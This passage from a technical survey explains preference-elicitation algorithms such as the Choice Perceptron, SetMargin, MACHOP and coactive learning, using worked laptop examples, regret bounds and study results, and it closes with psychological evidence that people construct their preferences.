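The *step size* η controls how far the weights move. Suppose the weights of M, S and L are (1, 1, 1), the step size is 1 and the user picks ML over MS. Then

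(1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 2).

If she had picked ML from all three laptops with two extras, the features of the two rejected laptops would average (0.5, 1, 0.5) and the new weights would be (1.5, 0, 1.5). Features can be any numbers and weights can be negative, so the method can handle problems that SetMargin can't.

The first option in each question is the best configuration under the current weights. For the second, the solver maximises

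γ × (distance from the first option) + (1 − γ) × (estimated utility),

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two options' features. With more than two options, the solver adds up this score over all the options after the first. Dragone and colleagues set γ to 1/t in round t, so that early questions compare very different options and later ones compare options that both look good.

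Here are the first four rounds for the laptop, starting again from weights of (1, 1, 1) and a step size of 1. The user always picks ML, and the program breaks ties in the order shown:

| Round | γ | First option | Second option | New weights (M, S, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ML | S alone | 2, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | ML | MS | 2, −1, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | ML | L alone | 3, −1, 3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | ML | M alone | 3, −1, 4 |

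From the third round on, every question compares ML with the same laptop minus an extra. Anyone who wants all the extras will pick ML, so her answers reveal nothing new. The recommendation happens to be right, but the program never checks it against SL. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* reports the same problem in practice. The first option was often at least as good as the second on every feature, so the answer was trivial to predict.

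### Why average regret falls

Dragone and colleagues proved an upper limit on the Choice Perceptron's average regret over T rounds, counting only the regret of the best option in each question. This limit falls in proportion to 1/√T if certain constants stay bounded. They adapted the proof from coactive learning, in which the user improves a proposal instead of choosing from a set. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced coactive learning, with a similar guarantee, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*.

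The proof assumes a *reasonable user*, whose chance of picking an option rises with its true utility. Such a user can still pick the worse of two options 49% of the time. Users who follow the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model are reasonable, but someone who always picks the first option on the screen is not.

The proof tracks w\*·w, the sum of each true weight times the corresponding estimated weight. This sum starts at zero because the estimated weights do. Let Δ be the feature difference in an update (chosen minus average rejected), F the greatest length of any configuration's feature vector, and ‖w\*‖ the length of the true weight vector.

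1. *Answers help on average.* An update raises w\*·w by η times the true utility of Δ. If the user chooses between two options whose utilities differ by d, and picks the better one with probability p, this utility is (2p − 1)d on average. That is never negative, because p is at least one half. For ML and MS with a 27% error rate, it is 0.46. An inequality due to Chebyshev extends the argument to larger sets.

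2. *High regret means large gains.* Let a, between 0 and 1, be a constant such that the expected utility of Δ is at least a times the regret of the worst option shown. The best option's regret is no larger than the worst one's, so the same limit holds for it. The exceptions are rounds in which the expected gain is zero. If there are U of them, each can hide a regret of up to 2F‖w\*‖. After T rounds, the expected value of w\*·w is therefore at least

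 aηT × (average regret) − 2aηF‖w\*‖U.

3. *The estimated weights grow slowly.* An update changes the squared length of w by 2η(w·Δ) + η²‖Δ‖². The second part is at most 4η²F². In the first, w·Δ measures how strongly the program already favoured the option the user picked. Let b be an upper limit on its average expected value. After T rounds, the expected squared length is then at most (2ηb + 4η²F²)T.

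4. *The two limits meet.* The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the expected value of w\*·w is at most ‖w\*‖ × √((2ηb + 4η²F²)T). It is also at least the amount in step 2. Dividing both by aηT gives

 average regret ≤ ‖w\*‖ × √(2b/η + 4F²) / (a√T) + 2F‖w\*‖U/T.

If regret stayed high, w\*·w would have to grow in proportion to T, but the length of w allows it to grow only in proportion to √T.

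### What the limit leaves open

The limit is loose. For the laptop, F is √2 and ‖w\*‖ is √50. Even with a = 1, b = 0 and U = 0, the limit only guarantees average regret below 20/√T points, so it takes 400 rounds to guarantee average regret below 1 point. If the user picks wrongly between ML and MS 27% of the time, a is at most 0.46 when that question comes up, and the same guarantee takes about 1,900 rounds.

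The designer doesn't control the constants a, b and U directly, because they depend on the user's preferences and mistakes as well as on the questions. Dragone and colleagues chose their query rule to raise a by showing very different options, and to keep b low by showing options with similar estimated utility. They argue informally that the rule does this but do not prove it.

From round 3 of the example above onwards, the program favours ML by the full estimated weight of the missing extra. Each answer then raises that weight, so b grows to about T/4. With this b, the limit given by the formula levels off at 5 points instead of falling towards zero, although ML appears in every question and the true regret is zero throughout. The 1/√T rate holds only if b stays bounded, a stays clear of zero and U grows no faster than √T.

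An average over rounds also doesn't suit most users. Someone buying a laptop wants one good answer at the end, unlike a delivery company that plans a new route every day. An average regret of 0.5 over 100 rounds could mean no regret in the first 90 rounds and a regret of 5 in each of the last ten. The average also counts the best option the program showed, even if the user picked another one by mistake.

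### Comparing the two methods

Dragone and colleagues first compared the methods on the test problem with 256 configurations, for up to 25 rounds. With two options per question, the Choice Perceptron had lower regret than SetMargin and one of two Bayesian methods, and higher regret than the other. It was much faster than the Bayesian methods and also faster than SetMargin, which spent most of its time readjusting its constants. Switching off this readjustment made SetMargin's recommendations much worse. (The Choice Perceptron adjusts its step size in a similar way.)

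On the personal-computer problem, with weights drawn uniformly between 1 and 100, the Choice Perceptron consistently had lower regret than SetMargin, even though its solver had only 20 seconds per question. With normally distributed weights and two options per question, SetMargin caught up after about 80 rounds.

In both cases, nearly every feature mattered to the simulated users. Teso and colleagues had called such users unrealistic for this problem, and they give SetMargin's sparsity term little to work with. Defresne and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 80% of the weights at zero, and the result was closer:

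| | SetMargin | Choice Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Questions until average relative regret fell below 10% | 62 | 51 |
| Average relative regret after 100 questions | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Users with no preference between the recommendation and the best machine | 75% | 55% |
| Seconds to choose a question | 1.9 | 0.54 |

The Choice Perceptron reached an acceptable machine sooner, but SetMargin ended with a better one. Defresne and colleagues left out the Choice Perceptron's step-size adjustment, which might have improved its results somewhat.

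The time needed to choose a question depends heavily on the solver's task. For delivery routes with 10 stops, the Choice Perceptron took a quarter of a second to choose a question. With 20 stops it took 52 seconds, and with 100 it exceeded a five-minute limit.

### Two, three or four options

In SetMargin's tests with 256 and 3,125 configurations, sets of three or four options tended to reduce regret in fewer rounds than pairs. But each set required comparing every pair in it, so three options took three comparisons and four took six. Pairs seemed to reduce regret the most per comparison.

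Teso and colleagues also tried sorting the options with fewer comparisons, and the results got worse. They suspect that one inconsistent answer led to several wrong conclusions. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* describes asking only for the best option, which avoids the extra comparisons.

Dragone and colleagues used such choices in their tests. For personal computers, offering three options instead of two helped the Choice Perceptron but, surprisingly, hurt SetMargin. The Choice Perceptron with two options did as well as SetMargin with three when the users' weights were uniform.

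The hardest test in the Choice Perceptron experiments was planning a trip among ten cities, with 15 activities on offer and 127 features. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user named two or three cities that the trip had to include. SetMargin would have needed about 300 yes-or-no variables, too many for a solver to handle while a user waits, so only the Choice Perceptron was tested.

Three options gave clearly lower average regret than two. Four did better than three for about 40 rounds and then considerably worse. Dragone and colleagues attribute the decline to the solver's 20-second limit, which may have stopped it before it found good sets. But raising the limit to 60 seconds didn't help, so the cause remains uncertain. Their measure also favours large sets, since an extra option can lower but never raise the regret of the best one shown.

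They recommend four or five options when configurations are small and the solver can easily build good sets, and two or three when configurations are large. People find large configurations harder to compare, which is another reason to show fewer of them.

### A test with people

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* tested the Choice Perceptron with 30 people, using two options per question. It learned which explanations of a Sudoku step each person found easiest to follow. The researchers then gave everyone a new puzzle with 56 steps, and for each step they chose between the explanation the program had built and the one with the fewest facts and rules:

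| Questions answered | Preferred the learned explanation | Preferred the smallest explanation | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| 30 | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| 50 | 39% | 43% | 19% |

After 10 questions, the participants would have been better off with the standard explanations. By 30, the program had learned something useful, but 20 more questions seem to have made it worse. The researchers suspect that it concentrated too much on options that already looked good, which a shrinking γ makes more likely. Results varied widely between participants, so part of the decline may be chance.

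The researchers also found that the Choice Perceptron is sensitive to the units of the features, because each update adds raw feature differences to the weights. If a laptop's price in euros were a feature, choosing a laptop that costs 50 euros less would change the weight of price by 50 and the weight of an extra by at most 1. After that one answer, the program would recommend almost only cheap laptops.

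## Making questions faster to compute and more varied

The Choice Perceptron needs a solver to build both options before each question, so the user may have to wait. For a delivery route with 20 stops, the wait is almost a minute. The two options are also often nearly alike, or one is plainly better, and then the program learns little from her answer.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* describes a framework with four criteria for a good comparison. Neither option should be at least as good as the other in every respect, both should be feasible, either answer should be about equally likely, and the remaining uncertainty should be similar in all directions. Searching for such a pair takes time. Defresne and colleagues drop the feasibility criterion, which removes almost all of the wait. A later method, MACHOP, enforces the first criterion, which makes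 the wait somewhat longer.

### A prepared pool of options

Defresne and colleagues generate 10,000 options before the user arrives. The program chooses questions by searching this pool and calls the solver only once, at the end, to build the recommendation.

The options in the pool are *relaxed solutions*, meaning they may break some of the hard constraints. To configure a computer, the program picks parts at random without checking whether they fit together. In the delivery problem, a driver may skip stops for a penalty but must visit enough of them to collect a minimum reward. To generate a route, the program shuffles the stops at random, ends the route when it reaches the warehouse, and ignores the minimum reward.

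A user can still say which of two such routes she prefers, and her answer is evidence about the same weights that apply to feasible routes. This doesn't work for every relaxation. A "route" made of two separate loops has a length and a fuel consumption, but it would be hard to judge because nobody could drive it.

The feasible computers are few enough to list, so Defresne and colleagues could check how the relaxation affects regret. After 100 questions, average relative regret was 1.9% with a pool of feasible machines and 2.2% with the relaxed pool, a difference that could be due to chance. The feasible pool took about 30 times as long to prepare. The simulations can't show how a real customer would react to seeing a computer she likes and then learning that nobody can build it.

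With the pool, choosing a question took 0.004 seconds when the options were computers or routes with 20 stops. For routes with 100 stops, choosing a question took 0.05 seconds after less than 20 minutes of preparation, while the Choice Perceptron ran past its five-minute limit. Defresne and colleagues report regret only for 10 and 20 stops. Even 20 stops have more than 10¹⁷ possible orders, so 10,000 random routes will probably include no good ones. The method relies on the user weighing distance against fuel the same way for bad routes as for good ones.

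### Scoring options by quality and disagreement

A pool also lets the program use scores that a solver could not easily maximise. Instead of one estimate of the weights, it keeps 25, called an *ensemble*. They start from different random values and learn from the same answers, so they tend to disagree most where the answers have settled least. In round t, each option's score is

score(y) = (1 − γ) × (mean estimated utility of y) + γ × (variance of those estimates), with γ = 1/t.

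Early questions favour options whose estimated values vary most, and later ones favour options with high estimated values. Variance involves products of components, which a linear objective can't contain, but it is easy to compute for each item in a list.

Suppose the ensemble has only three estimates for the laptop. They agree that memory is worth 4 and the light body 3, but put the screen at 1, 3 and 5. In round 2, the scores are:

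| Laptop | Three estimates of utility | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| MS | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| SL | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

MS and SL score highest, but "MS or SL?" would be a poor question. Both have the screen, so its weight cancels, and the answer depends only on memory and lightness, about which the estimates already agree. "ML or MS?" would be more useful. This problem arises because the program scores each option separately. Defresne and colleagues suggest that scoring pairs directly might help.

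The two highest-scoring options can also be near-copies of each other. To prevent this, the program divides the pool into five *clusters* of options with similar features, using a standard algorithm called k-means. For each question it picks two clusters at random and shows the highest-scoring option from each. (The computer problem had no clustering, because its yes-or-no features don't form natural groups.)

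For routes with 10 stops, average relative regret was 0.5% with clustering and 13.5% without it. Without clustering, 98.3% of the pairs would have come from a single cluster. The share of "no preference" answers rose from 0.7% to 8.0%, which is too small an increase to explain the higher regret. Most of the other answers probably also gave the program little information, because the two routes hardly differed.

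On the computer problem, regret was 2.2% when the score combined the mean and the variance, 2.7% with the mean alone, and 8.0% with the variance alone. Scoring by variance alone also favours uncertain options that have no chance of being the best.

### Smaller steps after expected answers

The perceptron update moves the weights by the same amount whether an answer was surprising or obvious. Defresne and colleagues replace it with *maximum likelihood*, which looks for the weights that make the user's answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Let Δ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The logarithm of the answer's probability is

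−log(1 + exp(−w·Δ)),

and its slope with respect to each weight wᵢ is pΔᵢ, where

p = 1 / (1 + exp(w·Δ)).

This p is the probability that the current estimate gave to the opposite answer. Moving the weights uphill therefore gives the update

new w = w + η × p × Δ.

It is the perceptron update multiplied by how surprising the answer was. Starting from weights of (1, 1, 1) for M, S and L, with a step size of 1, the two updates compare as follows:

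| Answers to "ML or MS?" | Perceptron | Likelihood step |
|---|---|---|
| ML | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| ML, then ML again | 1, −1, 3 | 1, 0.23, 1.77 |
| ML, then MS | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.23, 0.77 |

At first the program has no information about which laptop she prefers, so p is 0.5 and the weights move half as far as under the perceptron. When she repeats her answer, p falls to 0.27. The smaller steps also limit the effect of trivial questions. If memory already has a weight of 3, choosing ML over the same laptop without memory raises that weight by 0.05 instead of 1.

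In the last row, one answer each way should leave the screen and the light body equal, but the likelihood step favours the more recent answer because it was more surprising. Defresne and colleagues reduce this dependence on order by storing all the answers and refitting the weights to them after every question, making four passes over the answers each time. Without a limit on passes, the search for the best weights would never end if the answers never contradicted one another, because larger weights would always make them more probable.

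### What the changes achieved

Defresne and colleagues tested the new questions and the new update in every combination to separate their effects. The table gives the average relative regret after 100 questions and the number of questions needed to bring it below 10%. The first row is the Choice Perceptron and the last is the complete new method.

| Source of questions | Update | Computer: regret | Computer: questions | 10 stops: regret | 10 stops: questions |
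|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 2.7% | 66 |
| Pool | Perceptron | 7.7% | 67 | 1.1% | 29 |
| Solver | Likelihood, refitted | 8.6% | 47 | 1.4% | 25 |
| Pool | Likelihood, refitted | 2.2% | 50 | 0.5% | 20 |

For routes, each change helped by itself. For computers, only the combination lowered the final regret, and it also beat SetMargin's 4.9%. One possible reason is that the solver's questions often have obvious answers, and the likelihood update is designed to learn little from those.

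A computer buyer would still have to answer about 50 questions to get an acceptable machine, almost exactly as many as with the Choice Perceptron. But she would wait less, and she would get a better machine if she carried on to 100 questions. After 100 questions, 80% of the simulated buyers had no preference between the recommended machine and their best possible one, compared with 55% for the Choice Perceptron.

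The routing results look better, but that test was easier because there were only five weights to learn and the simulated users' weights came from a distribution that makes all five nearly equal. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work for a company that cares almost only about fuel. For 20 stops, Defresne and colleagues let the Choice Perceptron choose its questions from the pool too, which removed its waiting time. Its regret was 2.9%, compared with 1.4% for the new method.

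### MACHOP: ruling out obvious answers

In the pool method, variety depends on clusters and chance. MACHOP (Multi-Armed Choice Perceptron) keeps the solver but changes its objective. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* introduced it for choosing explanations of puzzle steps. For example, one explanation of why a Sudoku cell must contain a 6 cites eight filled cells and the rule for a single block, while another cites four filled cells and three rules. The second is smaller, but the researchers consider the first easier to understand. Twelve features count the different kinds of cells and rules an explanation uses, and the solver looks for the explanation with the lowest weighted total.

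The first change is a *non-domination constraint*, which requires the second option in each question to be better than the first on at least one feature. In the solver, each feature i has a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1. When zᵢ is 1, the second option must be better on feature i, and the constraint z₁ + … + z_n ≥ 1 requires at least one zᵢ to be 1.

In the laptop run, the Choice Perceptron never compared ML with SL. Under the new constraint, the second laptop must have the screen, the one extra that ML lacks. With the weights from that run, (2, −1, 3), the solver then picks SL in round 3. The constraint requires the designer to know which direction is better for each feature. That is reasonable for price, but not for screen size if some customers want a large screen and others a small one.

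The second change is *normalisation*, which puts features on a common scale. A standard method divides each feature by the largest value it could take. For explanations, this maximum is hard to estimate and usually overestimated, so most scaled values are tiny. MACHOP instead divides each feature by the larger of the two values in the current question. If two laptops cost 1,000 and 950 euros, their scaled prices are 1 and 0.95. Choosing the cheaper one then changes the weight of price by 0.05 times the step size, instead of 50 times the step size without scaling.

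This rule makes the same absolute difference count differently from question to question. Two extra facts count as 1 when the explanations use 0 and 2, but as 0.2 when they use 8 and 10. A weighted sum of the original counts would treat both cases alike. Even so, of the four rules the researchers tried, including no scaling, this one gave the lowest average regret.

The third change concerns the distance between the two options. The Choice Perceptron adds up their differences on all features equally, whereas MACHOP multiplies the difference on feature i by

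uᵢ = qᵢ + 2√(log Q / Nᵢ).

Here Q is the number of questions so far, Nᵢ is the number in which the options differed on feature i, and qᵢ is the share of those Nᵢ questions in which the user picked the option that was better on feature i. The formula comes from research on *multi-armed bandits*, the problem of choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. The first term favours features that seem to matter, and the second those the program has rarely tested.

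Suppose that after 20 questions, the laptops have differed in price 16 times and the user has picked the cheaper one 12 times. Price gets a value of 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. If the laptops have differed in fan noise only twice and the user picked the quieter one once, noise gets 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95, so the next question is more likely to involve noise. A feature that no question has tested gets an infinite value, so the program tries it as soon as it can.

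### MACHOP with simulated users

The researchers tested MACHOP on Sudoku and on logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, which ghost haunts which house. Each run had 100 questions. The simulated users gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, no matter how much the two explanations differed. This is a harsher test than one where users make mistakes mainly when the two explanations are almost equally good.

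Relative regret has a slightly different meaning here because lower totals are better. A value of 2.0 means that the learned explanation's total for the user is three times that of the best one.

| | Choice Perceptron | MACHOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, average relative regret | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Logic grids, average relative regret | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Logic grids, median | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Logic grids, worst run | 27.4 | 3.8 |

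The averages fell by about 80%. For logic grids, the median fell by only a third, so avoiding a few disastrous runs accounted for much of the improvement. That is still valuable to users, who can't know in advance whether they will get one of those runs.

The non-domination constraint lowered regret in seven of the eight set-ups where the researchers tested it. Weighting the distance by uᵢ reduced regret by about another 40%. Weighting the distance by the current estimates of the user's weights helped for Sudoku but not for logic grids, possibly because the program then kept testing whichever features had seemed important early on.

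None of this made the questions faster to compute. MACHOP took an average of 36 seconds to choose a Sudoku question and 49 seconds to choose a logic-grid question, partly because it searched for explanations of every unsolved cell. Fixing in advance which cell to explain, in an order based on the smallest explanations, cut the times to 12.5 seconds for Sudoku and 8 seconds for logic grids, but average regret rose to 0.6 and 1.4, respectively. A prepared pool of questions would be hard to use here because an explanation is valid only for a particular state of the puzzle.

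### Thirty people and a Sudoku

The participants in the Sudoku study of the Choice Perceptron also trained MACHOP and compared its explanations with the smallest ones, which served as an untrained default:

| Questions answered | Preferred MACHOP's explanation | Preferred the smallest | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 30 | 71% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 | 73% | 13% | 14% |

After 10 questions, participants preferred the untrained default more often, so stopping then would have left them worse off. After 30, they chose MACHOP's explanations over the default in 70.7% of comparisons, but the Choice Perceptron's in only 44.8%. At 30 and 50 questions, no participant picked the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. After 50 questions, MACHOP's share of wins ranged from 45% to 93% across participants, and the Choice Perceptron's ranged from 0% to 91%.

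This is unusually good evidence for the field, because real people judged what the program had built for them, and the difference was consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But participants never compared the two methods' explanations directly, and the explanations they said they preferred may not be the ones that would help them solve a puzzle. The human study tested all three changes together, so only the simulations indicate what each contributes.

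It is also unclear how far the result carries over to shopping. A Sudoku explanation takes seconds to read, and each participant judged hundreds of them in 45 to 90 minutes. Comparing two computers or holidays takes longer. Participants waited one to three seconds per question, which was less of a problem than the simulations had suggested. The researchers attribute the difference to some simulated users preferring complicated explanations, which take longer to compute.

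### Questions built from features alone

The pool method lets questions break some constraints. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) ignores all constraints until it has learned the weights. Participants compared two sets of results for the US heart transplant system on six measures, such as years of life gained per donor and the distance hearts travel. Neither set had to be achievable by any real policy.

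Because of this freedom, the hypothetical options can be limited to those whose features form a vector of length 1. The user's favourite then points in the same direction as her weights. For the laptop weights (5, 3, 4), the favourite is about (0.71, 0.42, 0.57). Finding the best hypothetical option is therefore the same as finding the weights, up to their overall scale.

The method begins with up to 30 questions that cut the region of possible weights near its centre. It then takes a list of millions of hypothetical options and removes every one that cannot beat the best found so far under any weights that fit the answers. The remaining questions compare options from this shrinking list. In simulations, the combination needed fewer questions than minimax regret or either phase alone. A method based on binary search needed about as few questions but had larger errors when answers were unreliable.

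The 26 people who completed the study each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. The learned weights then correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten more random questions. These figures describe only patient participants, because the researchers excluded people who gave up, on average after about eight questions. The list of hypothetical options also grows exponentially with the number of features. Six features already require millions of options, and the computer problem has 77 features.

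A system can learn from few comparisons without using hypothetical options. In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) proved that comparisons between feasible options can be enough to rank all of them. With n components and whole-number weights no larger than B, the number of comparisons grows like nB × log(nB). For 20 components and weights up to 10, this is on the order of 1,500 comparisons, which is too many for a person, though a recommendation doesn't require a full ranking.

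Other recent work keeps the solver but gives it easier problems. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) alternates between searching the region of routes that seems relevant to the user and solving small problems with a single objective. This avoids computing the whole *Pareto front*, the set of routes that no other route beats on every measure.

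Questions can be more informative without being harder to answer. *CRED* (2026) chooses pairs of robot movements for people to compare, in tasks such as moving objects over a table. Participants rated how easy the choices were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the typical rating was 6 for *CRED*'s questions, compared with 4.5 and 5 for two other methods.

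## Asking the user to improve or criticise a proposal

In the methods described so far, the program builds every option in a question and the user only picks one. Someone furnishing a room might find it easier to move the desk than to choose between layouts. Other methods therefore show her a single configuration and ask her to change it to suit her better, and sometimes to explain why her version is better. Asking for reasons raises a problem common to all elicitation, which is that people often work out what they want while answering.

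### Coactive learning

In each round of Shivaswamy and Joachims's *coactive learning*, the program shows the configuration with the highest estimated utility, and the user returns a better one. The program then updates the weights as in the Choice Perceptron, treating the user's version as the chosen option and its own as the rejected one.

Take the laptop user again, with true weights of 5, 3 and 4 for M, S and L. The program uses a step size of 1. It starts with weights of (1, 1, 1), under which all three laptops with two extras tie, and it happens to show SL:

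| Round | Program shows | User returns | Regret of the program's laptop | Utility gained | New weights (M, S, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SL | MS | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | MS | ML | 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 3 | ML | no change | 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 |

In round 1, she missed that ML would have been even better. The method allows for this because it needs only an improvement, not the best configuration.

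Sometimes a program can infer the improvement from what people do anyway. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the list stayed the same. The clicks were still informative when the experimenters had put a student's results in a worse order.

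### What counts as an informative improvement

An improvement is *α-informative* if it recovers at least a fraction α of the regret, apart from a slack term ξ for mistakes:

u(user's version) − u(program's version) ≥ α × (regret of the program's version) − ξ.

In the laptop example, the user recovered half the regret in round 1 and all of it in round 2, so her feedback is α-informative with α = 1/2 and no slack. If she changed ML into MS by mistake, she would lose 1 point when there was no regret to recover, and ξ would be 1 for that round. Any behaviour fits the definition with enough slack, so we can use it to measure feedback without assuming that users are competent.

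If the weights start at zero, the average regret over T rounds satisfies

average regret ≤ 2F‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT),

where F is again the greatest length of any feature vector and ‖w\*‖ the length of the true weight vector. The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second is the average slack divided by α, and it shrinks only if the user makes fewer or smaller mistakes over time. The program doesn't need to know α.

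The proof is the one adapted for the Choice Perceptron, but one step is simpler. Since the program shows the best configuration under its current weights, the user's version can't have a higher estimated utility. Each update therefore adds at most 4F² to the squared length of the weights. The Choice Perceptron has no such guarantee because its user may pick the option the program already favoured.

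For the laptop with α = 1/2, the first term is 40/√T, so guaranteeing average regret below 1 point takes 1,600 rounds, although the example took two. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no coactive algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, but their worst case gives the program a new problem in every round, each depending on a weight that no earlier round involved. Configuring one laptop with three extras is much easier than that.

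The interface affects α too. If the user could only add or remove one extra at a time, she couldn't improve SL, because a third extra would break the limit of two and removing one would make the laptop worse. She would return it unchanged, so the weights would stay the same and the regret would remain at 2. Users need to be able to make swaps, and when many parts depend on one another, a useful swap may involve several at once.

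### Arranging tables in a room

In a furniture test from *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, the program chose the sizes and positions of six, eight or ten tables in a room with fixed walls and doors. The features, such as the greatest and smallest distance between tables, described the whole layout.

Twenty simulated users each recovered a fifth of the regret per round. Their median average regret fell to 0.04 in about 50 rounds, whatever the number of tables. More tables slowed the solver so much that it was too slow for live use in the larger rooms. Stopping it early and showing its best layout so far kept the waiting time steady, but made the layouts slightly to moderately worse.

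The researchers also simulated two customers with recognisable tastes. For a café owner, the program began with a random layout, then moved towards small tables along the walls. For an office manager, it found an orderly arrangement first and the right kind of table later. Each final layout suited its customer. This shows that the same features can describe different tastes, although all of these tests used simulated users rather than people.

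### Improving one part at a time

A whole hotel or a week's schedule may be too much to take in, let alone improve. Dragone, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation*, cite a study in which some people showed signs of overload on logic puzzles with three variables and at most eight clauses. Their method divides a configuration into parts, such as the days of a trip or the rooms of a house, and works on one part per round:

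1. Pick a part at random.
2. Have the solver find the best version of that part under the current weights, leaving everything else as it is.
3. Show this part to the user and ask her to improve it.
4. Move the weights of the part's features by the feature difference.

The user also needs some context. To judge one day of a trip, she may need to see the days before and after it. For a room in a hotel, a summary such as the share of the budget already spent can replace the full plan.

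Some features belong to more than one part. For example, a traveller who likes to alternate museums and beaches cares about how day 3 relates to day 4. In step 2, the method counts this feature when it plans one of the two days but not the other. If it counted the feature for both, the two days could keep changing in response to each other and the plan might never settle. In step 4, the method updates all the part's weights if they failed to predict that the user would prefer her version. Otherwise, it updates only the weights of the features it counted in step 2.

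The result is a *local optimum*, a configuration that no change to a single part can improve. It may be far from the best. Suppose the jacket and trousers are separate parts, and a customer values an all-white outfit at 8, an all-black one at 5 and a mixed one at 0. If the program shows her the black outfit, changing either garment alone lowers the utility from 5 to 0, so she keeps it, even though the white outfit is worth 3 points more to her. Treating the outfit as one part solves this problem. A shared budget can cause the same problem in a hotel, where paying for a better bed in one room may require a cheaper sofa in another.

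The regret limit has the same form as before, but it covers only *conditional regret*, the loss from the current part given the rest of the configuration. It also has an extra term for the shared features that an update leaves out. Dragone and colleagues conclude that conditional regret falls towards zero, but this follows only if the extra term averages out. Their method stops when the user can't improve any part in two complete passes, because the configuration is then a local optimum. The second pass is necessary because, once later parts have changed, she may want to revise a part she approved early in the first pass.

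They tried the method on three problems:

| Problem | Whole configuration | One part | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of yes-or-no cells | 16 cells | 4 cells | 24 | about as good as improving whole grids, with less computing |
| Weekly training plan | 35 time slots | 1 day | 74 | very low regret within about 50 rounds |
| Hotel furnishing | 15 rooms | 1 room | 140 | regret reduced about tenfold in around 100 rounds |

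In the grid, each feature records whether two neighbouring cells differ. A whole grid has 65,536 possible settings but a part has only 16, which explains the saving in computing time. The training plan assigns activities such as running and push-ups to the hours when an athlete is free, and limits fatigue in each part of the body. In the hotel, the furniture and position of a room determine whether it counts as a suite, a dormitory or a normal room.

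These regrets are for complete configurations, so poor local optima were not a serious problem here. The training plan and the hotel both took about seven rounds per part. More informative improvements helped with the training plan, but for the hotel, users recovering 50% of the regret in a part instead of 30% made little difference. The main argument for the method is that people find parts easier to judge and so answer more reliably. This remains untested because the simulated users never made mistakes.

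### Do people have preferences to report?

Psychologists have long doubted that people have the fixed true utility that all these methods assume. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in which people contradicted themselves in a predictable way. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
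|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

When players chose between the safe bet and the long shot, the two were about equally popular. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

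One explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Something similar happens without gambles. When asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. When choosing, people seem to favour whichever option is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that is easy to justify.

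Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, particularly when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. In their 2006 collection *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Choosing can also change a preference. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, which Pommeranz and colleagues review, people came to think more highly of the attributes of the option they were about to choose and less highly of those of the one they were about to reject.

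"Constructive" has a different meaning in "constructive preference elicitation", where a solver constructs an option. A buyer with fixed tastes can order a laptop that nobody has assembled before, and the gamblers in Las Vegas constructed preferences between two bets that already existed. The two kinds of construction often occur together, though, because a new configuration is unfamiliar.

### The case against a fixed utility

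The idea that people construct their preferences raises an objection to elicitation. A utility function ranks any two options the same way however a program asks about them, but many people rank the same options in opposite ways when asked equivalent questions, so no single utility function fits all their answers. A program that asks a person for prices will learn different weights than one that asks the same person for choices. If neither set of weights is the true one, regret has no definite value, since it depends on true utility.

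Response models treat the contradictions as noise. This works for slips of attention, which fall on both sides and cancel out over many questions. Preference reversals mostly go in one direction, so they don't cancel out. Asking a hundred questions about prices would make the estimate of utility inferred from prices more precise, but no closer to the one inferred from choices.

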